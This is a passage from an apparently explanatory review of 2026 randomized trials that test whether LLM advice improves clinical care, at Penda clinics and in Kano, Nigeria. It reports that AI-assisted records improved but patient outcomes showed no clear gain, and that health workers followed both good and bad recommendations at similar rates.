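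Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with AI, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the difference, possibly because the two groups' patients were distributed differently across clinics. For example, the Zimmerman clinic treated 23 percent of the patients in the AI group and 9 percent of the others. If treatment fails more often at some clinics for reasons unrelated to AI, the raw percentages can be misleading.

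The adjusted results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more. A large absolute benefit is unlikely, since about 98 percent of patients in each group had no treatment failure. The earlier study found about 72 fewer treatment errors per 1,000 visits, so even 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients would mean that most errors a reviewer finds on paper do not lead to a treatment failure within two weeks.

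The trial did confirm that clinicians with AI produced better records. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to consider the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate in the AI group. But the groups did not clearly differ in correct antibiotic use, new diagnoses of high blood pressure or referrals of malnourished children.

Clinicians' under-reliance on the alerts seems to have limited the benefit, and poor advice was probably not the main obstacle. Experts rated 92 percent of 1,000 red alerts as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4 percent as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed 19.5 percent of the alerts, partly followed 57.3 percent and did not follow 23.2 percent. The experts considered the clinician's response justified in only 28 percent of cases. However, following part of an alert may sometimes have been enough.

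Rare successes could also matter without affecting the main result. Njeri, a clinical officer, heard an unusual sound in an infant's heart and referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect (Michigan Public, 2026). She credits AI Consult and says that on any other day she would have missed it. Two weeks may be too short for such a referral to change the outcome, and the defect is too uncommon to affect an average over thousands of patients. But one success does not show how often AI Consult prevents such a mistake. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions.

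### Judging the advice by the patient or by the record

Experts who read only the record cannot see what the clinician failed to notice or write down. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) avoided this limitation in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, a trial at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, that ran from January to May 2025. The main text does not name the language model used.

Each of 660 patients first saw one of 21 community health workers, who wrote a care plan, received the model's comments and revised the plan. A doctor at the clinic then examined and treated the same patient independently. Afterwards, the doctor compared the health worker's original and revised plans without knowing which was which. For safety, neither plan affected the patient's treatment.

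The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54 percent of patients and said that the model helped them provide better care in 95 percent of cases. The doctors who had examined the patients found errors in 64 percent of the original plans. The share was 0.9 percentage points lower for the revised plans, a difference that could be due to chance. The revised plans left out necessary medicines slightly less often but included more useless tests.

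Three university doctors also reviewed the plans for 59 of the patients, using only the written records. They found errors in the revised plans 15.8 percentage points less often than in the original plans. The doctors who had examined the same 59 patients found a reduction of only 3.6 points, which was not statistically significant.

The university doctors may have been right, since they had more training. The difference seems to come mainly from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the university doctors considered the model's suggestions more valuable. The doctors at the clinic may have known that these patients had more urgent problems or were unlikely to follow the treatment. Still, the disagreement is a reason not to take the improved records at Penda as proof that care improved as much.

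Laboratory tests provided a standard independent of both groups of doctors. After reading the model's comments, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that turned out negative. But they added 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary infections, and only one of each was positive. The revisions did not significantly improve treatment for any of the three conditions.

Abaluck and colleagues then used another model, GPT-5, to sort the recommendations by whether they would bring the health worker's plan closer to the doctor's. The table gives averages per patient.

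| Effect of the recommendation | Made | Followed | Share followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer to the doctor's plan | 1.98 | 0.74 | 37% |
| Further from the doctor's plan | 1.32 | 0.44 | 34% |
| Unclear | 0.45 | 0.09 | 19% |

The health workers followed recommendations that moved them away from the doctor's plan almost as often as those that moved them towards it. They were told to treat the advice as possibly wrong and to adopt only what they agreed with, but they still did not filter it well. If the doctor's plan is a reasonable standard, this is direct evidence against the weighting premise.

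Missing information explained only part of the problem. When the researchers reran the model with the doctor's notes on the patient's symptoms instead of the health worker's, its advice on laboratory tests improved. But it still made more than one recommendation per patient that would have moved the plan further from the doctor's.

### What newer models could change

All the named models that gave advice in these trials are much weaker than those available in late 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. Agweyu and colleagues describe their own results as a benchmark for a particular time. The reasons people gained so little are more likely to remain relevant.

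The trials published in 2026 support Goh and colleagues' finding that access to a capable model does not guarantee better decisions, and extend it to members of the public and to health workers with less training than doctors. They also confirm the earlier Penda study's finding that records improve, but they do not show that patients recover more often. None of them uses a newer model to repeat Goh and colleagues' test of doctors. Sánchez last searched four medical research databases in August 2026 and found no other randomized trial of open-ended diagnostic reasoning that met the review's criteria.

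Models with better medical knowledge would help most where the advice was poor. In Nigeria, about a third of the recommendations moved the plan away from the doctor's, so a more accurate model could have helped considerably even if health workers still followed only about a third of its advice. The chatbots in the British experiment also often chose the wrong action when given the full scenario, so better medical knowledge could help there too.

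More knowledge would help less with the other failures. Llama 3 named a relevant condition 99 percent of the time when given all the facts, but its users still did worse than people without a chatbot. A newer model might help users by prompting them for missing symptoms and giving one clear recommendation instead of several possibilities. At Penda, where most of the alerts were already sound, a better model would have to get clinicians to act on more of them. That could become dangerous if clinicians stopped checking the alerts. Sánchez cites a trial in which a model's wrong advice misled even doctors trained in how AI works.
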